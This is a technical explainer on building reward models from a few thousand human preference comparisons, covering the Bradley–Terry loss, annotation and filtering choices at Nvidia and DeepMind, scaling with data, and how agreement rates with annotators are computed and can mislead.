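# Reward models trained on a few thousand human comparisons, and what 90 percent agreement with annotators shows

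## How human comparisons become a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that gives a piece of AI output a single score. Its developers train it on human choices between pairs of outputs, so that the outputs people prefer score higher. This is meant to save human labour, since a network trained on a few thousand choices can score millions of outputs that nobody has read. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often its scores agree with human choices not used in its training, and many people take a rate near 90 percent as proof that it works.

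A prompt is the text a user sends to a language model, and a response is the text the model returns. The model assigns a probability to every possible response and samples one, so two responses to the same prompt usually differ. The policy is the language model that writes the responses and that the process is meant to improve. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program uses trial and error to increase a numerical reward. An annotator is a person who reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the mark make up a preference pair.

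The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes a pair of responses from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response, but the label doesn't show whether the reason was the correct name, the caution or the fuller answer.

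The method began in video games and robot simulators. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- or two-second clips and asked which showed the better behaviour. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. With 700 comparisons per task, their simulated robots did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave more mixed results. The team also used 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. Their annotators picked the best of four responses 5,000 times for style tasks and 60,000 times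 for summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, then improved the summaries with a larger and more careful collection of comparisons. In 2022, researchers applied the method to general assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which by then was already OpenAI's default model for developers, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two responses at every turn.

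### From choices to scores

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, with a small layer that has one output. The network processes the prompt and the response together. Its internal state at the end of the text is a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, for example), and the new layer computes a weighted sum of them. This sum is the score, written r(A) for a response A.

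Annotators never supply a score, though, only a choice, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that A beats B to p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the form that reward models use. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p(A) = exp(r(A)), which lets the scores take any value, negative ones included. Then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)):

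P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. It works like the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings, which gives the chance that one beats the other. By Bai and colleagues' conversion, a margin of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Training adjusts the network's weights so that the human choices become as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice:

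loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

Three margins show how it behaves.

| Margin, r(A) − r(B) | Probability that the annotator chooses A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A margin of 0 gives no information about which response the annotator chose, and the loss is the same for either choice. At a margin of 3, the formula puts the odds at about 20 to 1 for A. The loss is then close to zero if the annotator chose A, and about sixty times larger if the annotator chose B.

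During training, each pair changes the scores in proportion to one minus the probability that the network assigns to the human choice. This value is 0.5 when the two responses score the same, 0.27 when the annotator's choice scores 1 point higher, and 0.05 when it scores 3 points higher. The network therefore learns very little from pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin, and learns mostly from close pairs and pairs it orders wrongly. When an annotator mislabels an easy pair, the network's correct ordering counts as wrong, so the pair pushes the scores strongly in the wrong direction.

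Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability and loss as scores of 102 and 101. The added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A network that added 5 points to every response to a cooking prompt would fit the labels exactly as well as before. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and the labels do not show whether a response that scores 4 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 3 on another. Developers fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that responses written by annotators averaged 0, while Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to mean 0 and variance 1.

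Unlike shifting the scores, stretching them changes the predicted probabilities. If every score doubles, a margin of 1 becomes a margin of 2 and the probability rises from 73 to 88 percent. This changes the loss, but not how often the chosen response gets the higher score, because the order of the two responses stays the same.

Bai and colleagues tested whether people choose as the formula assumes. They sorted test pairs by margin and compared how often their reward models matched the human choice with how often the formula predicts they would. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the predicted curve very closely. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident, meaning that people agreed with its ordering a little more often than its margins implied. The formula also implies that the chance of a person choosing the lower-scored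 option shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Christiano and colleagues doubted this, because people press the wrong button at a steady rate however obvious the answer is. Their version assumed that one answer in ten was random, which keeps the predicted probability below 95 percent at any margin.

### What developers do with the scores

The best-known use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Over a training run this happens a great many times: Ziegler and colleagues used two million responses per run, against at most 60,000 human choices. They also subtracted a penalty from the score, and most later work has kept it. With π for the policy in training and ρ for the language model it started from, the quantity to maximise for a response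 y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

The penalty grows as the policy makes a response more probable than the starting model did, and β sets its strength. It is partly meant to keep the policy near text that the reward model can still score validly. The reward model was trained on a limited set of comparisons, so a policy that moves far enough from the starting model will produce responses unlike any the annotators saw.

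Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The system draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. Drawing more responses raises the expected score, but each extra draw takes more computation and adds less than the one before. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) is about this trade-off. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use more computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

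Reward models also filter training data, in a procedure called rejection sampling. Developers draw several responses to each of many prompts, keep the highest-scoring ones and train the policy to imitate them. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses each, and compares two ways of keeping five responses. The first keeps the best response to each prompt. The second keeps the five highest-scoring responses overall, which include two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. Only the second rule compares scores across prompts, and training on comparisons within a prompt does not determine how those scores should compare.

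This is still current practice, mostly for tasks where no program can check the answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) studies what is now the usual arrangement, which combines a verifier (an automatic check of the answer) for tasks such as mathematics with a reward model for open-ended chat. Many teams no longer collect the comparisons themselves. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model that another group had released. The recipe takes its prompts from the comparison data that Anthropic released in 2022, but in reinforcement learning every reward comes from the reward model, not from the human labels in that data.

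### A reward model that matches 540 labels out of 600

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A team collects 1,000 prompts and makes three preference pairs from each, for 3,000 pairs in all. One annotator labels each pair once. The team trains a reward model on the 2,400 pairs from 800 of the prompts and keeps the 600 pairs from the other 200 prompts for testing, so no test prompt appears in training.

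Those 600 pairs are the held-out set, which the team keeps out of training and uses only for testing. The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the human label marks as better. In the example, the reward model matches the label on 540 of the 600 pairs, an agreement rate of 90 percent, while random guessing would match about 300.

If every test pair had the same reward margin and people chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, 90 percent agreement would require a margin of about 2.2, or odds of nine to one on every pair. Real test sets mix obvious pairs with close ones, and very different mixtures can produce the same 90 percent.

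The agreement rate also depends on whose choices the labels record. When OpenAI trained a model to summarise, its annotators favoured sentences copied whole from the source text, and the model learned to copy. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says that the annotators' preferences "did not always match our own". The choice of pairs matters too. Bai and colleagues found that agreement fell when they kept only pairs in which both responses scored highly, and a policy produces more such pairs as it improves. A reward model that works well for one use may also do worse in another. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes several that did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but lagged in reinforcement learning, because their training did not match the policy or its prompts. Interpreting the 540 matches in the example therefore requires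 knowing whose choices the model matched, on which pairs, and what the model will be used for.

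## Collecting and training on a few thousand pairs

Real teams make many more decisions than the team in the invented example, which labelled 3,000 pairs once each. Two datasets of a few thousand pairs are documented in enough detail to show those decisions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes 7,118 pairs that Nvidia collected to train reward models for general assistants. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier DeepMind dataset with a narrower purpose. DeepMind's language model took several people's opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits, and wrote statements that the group might accept. The reward model took one person's opinion and predicted which of two statements that person would agree with more. DeepMind trained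 it on 6,639 pairs at first and on 3,795 more after a second round of collection.

### From prompts to labels

The first step is to collect prompts. Nvidia took about 10,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. DeepMind needed thousands of questions on which reasonable people in Britain disagree. Its researchers wrote 152, used a language model to produce 3,500 in the same style, and removed some, including those likely to attract extremist views or discriminatory language. They sorted the remaining 2,922 into 110 topics and kept some topics out of training, so that one of their two test sets contained only topics absent from training. Otherwise, a question about taxing junk food could appear in training and a near copy of it in both test sets.

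Next, the team chooses which models write the responses. DeepMind used the model it was improving, in two rounds. The model worked from a prompt alone in the first round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on that round's data before the second. Such pairs are on-policy, meaning that the policy in training wrote the responses, so they resemble what the reward model will later have to score. They become outdated as the policy changes, which is one reason to collect in rounds. The order of the responses can also confound the comparisons. In Nvidia's data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that people may favour what they read last. Randomizing the order within each pair would have separated these two effects.

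Written guidelines settle cases on which annotators would otherwise disagree. Nvidia told its annotators to prioritize following the instructions, then factual correctness, then formatting, then clarity. They had to search the internet when unsure of a fact, and to prefer the shorter response when everything else was equal. In one worked example, the prompt is for a list of four items marked with lower-case letters, starting from d. One response used capital letters and also made mistakes about respiration, so Nvidia rated the other "much better". A company that cared less about exact formatting would have written different rules and collected some different labels, so a reward model that matches the labels has partly learned the guidelines.

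Nvidia's annotators chose among six degrees of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3). A seventh option was for pairs in which neither response was valid, such as two different wrong answers to a question about the time in Singapore. The team left out a tie option because it wanted annotators to look hard for small differences. MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs with four labels each, does allow ties. When Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on it for *ResponseRank*, they discarded the 26 percent of labels that were ties. Although Nvidia did not allow ties, it still discarded the 22 percent of its tasks in which the annotators' preferences averaged out to about zero.

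DeepMind's participants rated their agreement with each of six statements from 1 to 7 instead of comparing statements directly, and the researchers turned the six ratings into 15 pairs. This saves effort, but the 15 pairs are not separate judgements, since one careless rating affects the five pairs that contain it. Ratings are also coarse. Nvidia's annotators gave both ratings and comparisons, and they consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on direct comparisons and another on pairs derived from ratings. They tested both on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is roughly the percentage of pairs that a model orders correctly. The model trained on direct comparisons scored 93.7, and the one trained on derived pairs scored 92.9.

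To find careless annotators, DeepMind showed each person every statement twice, in a new random order, and measured how well their two sets of answers agreed using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. DeepMind removed everyone who scored below 0.6, which left 1,028 of 1,524 people. This check detects people who click at random, but it misses people who make the same mistake twice.

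Bakker and colleagues then removed every pair whose ratings differed by one point or less, so that "agree" against "strongly agree" did not count as a preference. Training became faster and the reward model did better in evaluation. It improved even when they removed only exact ties from the evaluation pairs, so an easier test did not fully explain the gain.

Nvidia's rule needed several labels for each pair. The company Scale AI gave every task to three to five annotators. Nvidia kept the three most similar labels, discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. The first two rows below are from the paper, and the third is invented.

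| Labels | Three most similar | Span | Rounded average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1 | Discarded: span too wide |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | 0 | Discarded: no clear preference |
| −2, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Kept: Response 2 is better |

In the second row, two of the three annotators preferred Response 1, but the pair was still discarded. In the third, one annotator preferred Response 1, but the final label doesn't show it. The final data therefore makes the annotators look far more unanimous than they were. The width rule removed 10 percent of the tasks, and most of the other discarded tasks had an average of zero. About 10,000 prompts, and probably 30,000 or more individual judgements, produced 6,766 training pairs and 352 validation pairs.

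### More pairs or more labels per pair

A team that can afford 3,000 labels could label 3,000 pairs once. It could also label 1,000 pairs three times and use the majority label, meaning the response that most of the annotators chose. Suppose that each annotator picks the truly better response 75 percent of the time, and that annotators make their mistakes independently. The first plan then yields about 2,250 right labels and 750 wrong ones. In the second, the majority is right with probability

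0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

which gives about 844 right labels and 156 wrong ones. The second set is cleaner. But wrong labels scattered at random pull the network in no consistent direction, so what it can learn depends largely on how far the right labels outnumber the wrong ones. That surplus is 1,500 in the first plan and 688 in the second. The first plan also covers three times as many responses, though it brings more random noise with it.

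Repeated labels also show which pairs people dispute, an advantage this arithmetic leaves out. With one label per pair, nobody can tell a close call from an annotator's mistake. Nvidia used the disagreements to filter its data, and Wang and colleagues measured the effect. Their reward model scored 93.7 on RewardBench with the full filtering, 92.7 when they put back the pairs with a wide span of labels, and 92.3 when they also averaged all the labels instead of the three most similar. The smaller, cleaner set was better, but the comparison doesn't show whether to spend a budget on repeated labels or on more pairs. Nvidia paid for all the labels either way, and nobody trained a model on the 30,000 or so single-label pairs that the same money could have bought.

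A reasonable compromise is to buy one label for most training pairs and several for each test pair. Random labeling mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of training pairs, but in a test set they make a good reward model look worse than it is.

### Training the network

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so 3,000 labels hold at most 375 bytes, which is too little to teach a network to read. A reward model gets nearly all of its language ability from the model it is initialized from, and training on the labels only adapts that ability to predicting what annotators prefer.

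A reward model can start from a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, or an instruction-tuned one, which has also learned to answer requests. In early trials at Nvidia, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B made a better reward model than the pretrained version. DeepMind started from Chinchilla, its pretrained 70-billion-parameter model, because its fine-tuned model's inputs looked too different from the reward model's.

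The new layer that produces the score starts with random weights, so its first scores are meaningless, and the large corrections that follow could disturb the rest of the network. DeepMind's researchers therefore trained only the new layer for the first tenth of a pass over the data. Nvidia's best recipe first trained the network to predict the helpfulness ratings, from 0 to 4, and then trained it on comparisons. This raised the RewardBench score from 92.7 to 93.7, although some of the gain may come from the extra information in the ratings.

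The number of passes over the data is small, and sometimes less than one.

| Work | Starting model | Training pairs | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues, first round | Chinchilla 70B, pretrained | 6,639 | 0.5 |
| Bakker and colleagues, second round | Chinchilla 70B, pretrained | 10,434 | 0.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6,766 | 1 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | about 5,800 | 2 or 3 |

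With 128 pairs in each update, Nvidia's single pass took only about 53 updates. Networks of this size can easily memorise a few thousand labels. On a second pass, the network can lower its loss by widening the margins on pairs it has memorised, even if it has learned nothing general. Wider margins raise the loss on new pairs that the network orders wrongly. When Wang and colleagues tried more than one pass, the loss on their validation pairs rose drastically and the RewardBench score fell. DeepMind's pairs stopped being useful even sooner, because each statement appeared in several pairs and the network had trained on most statements more than once before it finished a single pass.

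Other precautions against memorising are called regularisation. Developers use a low learning rate, which keeps each update small, and weight decay, which pulls the weights gently towards zero. DeepMind also left most of Chinchilla unchanged and trained only its last 25 layers.

Developers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and must choose which to use. DeepMind stopped training when the loss on its validation questions no longer fell. Nvidia took the three checkpoints with the lowest validation loss, added the last one, and reported whichever scored highest on RewardBench. Selecting on the benchmark slightly inflates the reported scores and makes half-point differences between recipes hard to trust. The best checkpoint can also depend on the test. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments, two training passes gave 74.2 percent agreement with the majority labels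 on held-out MultiPref pairs, and three gave 70.9 percent. On RewardBench 2, three passes scored 52.6 and two scored 51.1, a difference small enough to be chance.

Nvidia's team also used the strength ratings, multiplying the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3 according to whether annotators had called the winner slightly better, better or much better. When the model scores the winner 1 point higher, a "much better" pair then has a loss of 0.94 instead of 0.31, and it pushes the scores three times as hard. The weighting raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. With the ratings stage and a final adjustment that exaggerated the second stage's changes, the score reached 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024.

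The team then used this reward model to train Llama 3.1 70B and tested the results on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts on which a GPT-4 model judges how often a response beats one from an older GPT-4. The starting model scored 55.7. Training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the score to 58.6, while a simpler algorithm called REINFORCE raised it to 85.0. Both runs used the same reward model, with the same agreement rate, so the size of the gain depended heavily on how the team used its scores.

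### What more pairs buy

In DeepMind's second round, which used comparisons from real people, the reward model's agreement rate rose by about one percentage point with 57 percent more pairs.

Human labels are too expensive for large experiments on this question, so researchers often replace the annotators with a gold reward model, a fixed model whose scores count as the true human preference. It labels the pairs, and the researchers train smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

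To test whether small datasets simply gave the network too few updates, Gao and colleagues made four passes over the same data instead of one. The true quality of the responses that the proxy selected did not change, while one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

The figure of 2,000 applies to the GPT-3 models of that time, and newer starting models need less data. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of their data, fewer than 600 pairs, it already agreed with the majority label on 71.0 percent of held-out pairs. With all of the roughly 5,800 pairs and the same three passes, the rate was 70.9 percent. The same increase in data raised the score on RewardBench 2 from 33.2 to 52.6. The additional pairs considerably improved the network's performance on unfamiliar prompts, but agreement on held-out pairs from the same dataset did not reflect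 this improvement.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for a general rule for how the benefit grows with the number of comparisons, M. They began with a simplified mathematical model in which the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. K is the policy's divergence from the starting model, the average over its own responses of the log ratio in the reinforcement learning penalty. The gain Δ, the rise in average true quality over the starting model, then obeys

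Δ ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part that depends on M has a short proof. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Since qualities are independent, the labels give no information about any other response, and choosing one of those gains nothing on average. A policy can therefore do no better than to pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. Let Z be how far that best response lies above average, or zero if none does. For any positive number t,

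exp(t · E[Z]) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2)

where E stands for the average. The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards. The second replaces the maximum over the compared responses with a sum over all of them, which can only be larger. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

and the value of t that makes the right side smallest turns it into σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). A similar argument gives σ√(2K) for a policy that may move only a distance K.

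With p = 1 and 3,000 comparisons, log(6,001) is 8.70 and the bound is 4.17σ. With 300,000 comparisons, log(600,001) is 13.30 and the bound is 5.16σ. Using a hundred times as many comparisons raises the bound by about 24 percent. The bound grows slowly for the same reason that the tallest of 600,000 people is not much taller than the tallest of 6,000.

This calculation illustrates the bound and does not predict how any particular system will behave. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, which the mathematical model allows only through p. The calculation also assumes that K is not the tighter limit. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so it would need about 16,000 responses per prompt to reach a divergence of 8.7.

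Aouad and colleagues tested the rule in an experiment. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which were used to train proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the researchers drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the value of n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest true quality. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peak gains, and a curve in log M explained 99.0 percent. A curve in √M explained 80.3 percent and a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent. With noisy labels, the log M curve fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the √(log M) curve, so the experiment is stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the exact formula. On either curve, doubling a large dataset adds no more than doubling a small one.

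Each prompt in this experiment supplied 300 comparisons, so 3,000 comparisons covered only ten prompts, while Nvidia's 7,118 pairs each had a different prompt. A few thousand pairs on a few thousand prompts could follow a different curve. The labels also came from a network, so they lacked the variation that human annotators show from day to day and from one person to another.

### Getting more from the same labels

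If each new label adds less than the last, it makes sense to get more from the labels already bought. ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, estimates the strength of each preference from a signal such as how much the annotators agreed. It trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger margins, using only the order of the strengths within small groups of pairs. For MultiPref, a clear vote counts as 1 and a slight vote as 0.5, so three clear votes for one response and a slight vote for the other give a strength of (3 − 0.5)/4, or about 0.63.

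With this signal, ResponseRank scored 55.6 on RewardBench 2, against 52.6 for standard training, and it matched standard training with about 30 percent fewer pairs. But the signal needs four labels for each pair, where standard training used one. To match standard training on 1,000 pairs, a team would need about 700 pairs but 2,800 labels. Among signals that need less labeling, annotators' own statements of preference strength raised the score by 0.6 points, which could be chance, and response times made the result worse than standard training. Response times were used on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is strong, but MultiPref's annotators also had to write justifications and answer other questions, which probably obscured any difference in how quickly they decided.

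Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) started *GFRIEND* with 3,000 labelled pairs and automatically generated more training examples from them. Their judge is a language model that reasons in writing about two responses and then names the better one, instead of outputting a scalar score. For each pair, they sample several judgements and check them against the human label. They then match each correct judgement with each incorrect one, so two correct and three incorrect judgements give six training examples from one label. Training makes the correct judgements more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, with the most weight on examples where the model was confident in both.

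Zhao and colleagues report results similar to those of models trained on much larger datasets. However, they picked their 3,000 pairs for quality from a public set of 80,000, which a team starting from nothing would not have. Written judgements can also take hundreds of times more computation than a single score. At Nvidia, models trained to write a justification before choosing scored at most 88.1 on RewardBench, well below the models that output a score.

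Choosing pairs before anyone labels them avoids the need for a large labelled set. Language models can easily produce many responses, and eight responses to a prompt make 28 possible pairs. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, generate a large pool of responses and send only the most informative pairs to annotators. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the information in a label is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the first response wins. This product is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3. Their choice of pairs also depends on which differences between responses matter most for the final policy. In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, their method needed fewer labels than common ways of choosing pairs. They trained the policy directly on the labels, without a separate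 reward model, so it is unknown how much the method would help reward models.

This advice seems to conflict with DeepMind's practice of discarding near-ties. The formula assumes that a label on a close pair is only as random as the closeness of the two responses implies. If annotators are also tired or careless, more of the labels on close pairs will be wrong than the formula predicts. Selecting close pairs therefore makes the most sense when annotators are careful. It also lowers the expected agreement rate on those pairs.

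Large datasets need this kind of care too. Anthropic's 2022 data contains more than 160,000 pairs, yet Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which Llama 3 70B, trained on it, did not pass 60 percent on RewardBench's hardest chat category. The same model passed 80 percent after training on Nvidia's ratings of responses to about 10,000 prompts. The two datasets differ in age and format as well as quality, so the comparison is rough. In experiments with far more data, Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models released in 2025, improved when its developers added curated pairs but not when they added uncurated ones.

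## How agreement is computed

In the invented example, the reward model matched 540 of 600 human labels. That count depends on several decisions that the percentage alone doesn't show. For n test pairs, write y⁺ for the response that the human label marks as better and y⁻ for the other one. Then

agreement rate = (number of pairs with r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)) / n

*RewardUQ* (2026), a software framework for comparing reward models, uses this definition under the name "win rate". The inequality is strict, so a pair counts as a mismatch if both responses get the same score.

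### Ties

A reward model that outputs a finely graded number rarely gives two different responses the same score, but a language model that writes out a score often does. In an experiment in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses one at a time from 0 to 100, and 59.8 percent of 7,000 pairs tied. When GPT-5 saw both responses together and could still call a tie, the share fell to 3.9 percent. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference had a preference, GPT-5 nearly always picked a winner when it compared the responses directly, and it was right 78.5 percent of the time. GPT-5 could therefore tell many of these responses apart, but its separate scores were too coarse to show the difference.

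Suppose a model of this kind orders 516 of the 600 test pairs correctly, orders 36 wrongly and ties on 48. Its agreement rate could be any of these:

| Treatment of the model's ties | Calculation | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as mismatches | 516 / 600 | 86.0% |
| Count as half a match | 540 / 600 | 90.0% |
| Leave out | 516 / 552 | 93.5% |

*IRPM* (2026) trains a reward model that writes out its scores, and gives half credit for ties because breaking them with a coin flip would give the same result on average. Its 32-billion-parameter model tied on 8.2 percent of pairs, so how ties are counted matters about as much there as in the table.

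Annotators can also call a tie. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 and the human gave the same verdict 66 percent of the time when "tie" counted as a possible verdict, and 85 percent when the researchers left ties out. Without ties, a random guesser matches half the time instead of a third, and the remaining pairs are easier.

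Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, show the second effect. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), users call more ties when the two models are closely matched, so results without ties are a best case. Nvidia discarded the 22 percent of tasks with no clear average preference, so any agreement rate measured on the remaining pairs is also a best case.

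If human ties are kept, computing agreement requires a rule for when a reward model's scores count as a tie. *R²LR* (2026), on reward models for image editing, sets a threshold and treats any smaller difference between two scores as a tie. A human tie then counts as a match only if the model's scores also tie. A wider threshold matches more human ties but turns some correct orderings into mismatches, so the threshold has to be chosen using data outside the test set.

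### Which label counts as right

The human label in the formula can be one annotator's choice, the majority label, or an adjudicated label, which annotators or a senior reviewer settle on after discussing a disagreement. The same reward model can have very different agreement rates depending on which label is used.

Suppose that every annotator picks the truly better response 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, and that a reward model always picks it. The model matches a single label 80 percent of the time. It matches the majority of three labels with probability

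0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

The same reward model can agree with 90 percent of majority labels and 80 percent of single annotators' labels. Disagreement among annotators also limits how high either rate can go.

Majority labels can also distort comparisons between models and people. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is 1/3, but a model that votes A agrees with two of the three people and scores 2/3. In their data, two humans agreed on 81 percent of first-part comparisons without ties, while a human agreed with the human majority on 90 percent. If the majority includes the person's own vote, the 90 percent figure partly counts people agreeing with themselves.

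*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) removes this overlap by comparing each rater with the median of the other raters. The paper applies the method to three published tests of language models as judges of code summaries, commit messages (notes describing a change to a program) and code readability. In all three, the judge originally reported as best fell below this human baseline overall. On the commit messages that raters disputed most, GPT-4 had seemed better than people at judging how well a message explained the change, but the fairer baseline reduced that advantage.

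Adjudication removes careless mistakes, but the result depends on what the reviewers see. In the MT-Bench study, when a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent. If a team wrote such changes into its reference labels, an unchanged judge's agreement would rise from 85 percent to about 90.

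### Pairs or prompts

The invented team made three pairs from every prompt, so averaging over pairs gives the same rate as averaging over prompts. The two rates can differ when some prompts have more pairs than others. Suppose 100 prompts have one pair each and 20 prompts have 15 pairs each, as DeepMind's six statements per question would produce. A model that matches 70 of the first 100 labels and 290 of the other 300 has an agreement rate of 90 percent over pairs. If each prompt counts equally, the average is 74 percent, which is closer to what a user with a new prompt should expect. Averages over categories involve the same choice, because a small category can count as much as a large one.

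Another measure is the share of prompts on which the model gets every pair right. The 60 mismatches in the invented example could fall on 60 different prompts, leaving 140 of the 200 prompts, or 70 percent, without a mistake. They could also fall on only 20 prompts, three on each, leaving 90 percent without a mistake. RewardBench 2 uses a similar measure in most of its categories. The model scores four responses and must give the best one the highest score. Random guessing gets 25 percent on this test and 50 percent on pairs, so percentages from the two are not comparable.

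### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa puts tests with different guessing rates on one scale. Suppose that two raters sort the same items into categories, and that the first uses category k for a share a(k) of the items and the second for a share b(k). If they labelled independently, they would both choose k on a share a(k) × b(k) of the items. Adding these products over all categories gives the chance agreement, p_e. With p_o for the agreement actually observed, the raters have gained p_o − p_e out of a possible 1 − p_e, so

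κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

For preference pairs, the categories are "first response better" and "second response better". If the order is random, the human label is "first" half the time. A reward model that prefers the first response in a share q of the pairs then has a chance agreement of

0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5

whatever q is. Kappa becomes (p_o − 0.5)/0.5, or 2 × p_o − 1, and 90 percent agreement becomes 0.80. In the example, guessing would match 300 of the 600 labels, and the reward model gained 240 of the other 300. Kappa adds no information here, since it is the agreement rate on a different scale.

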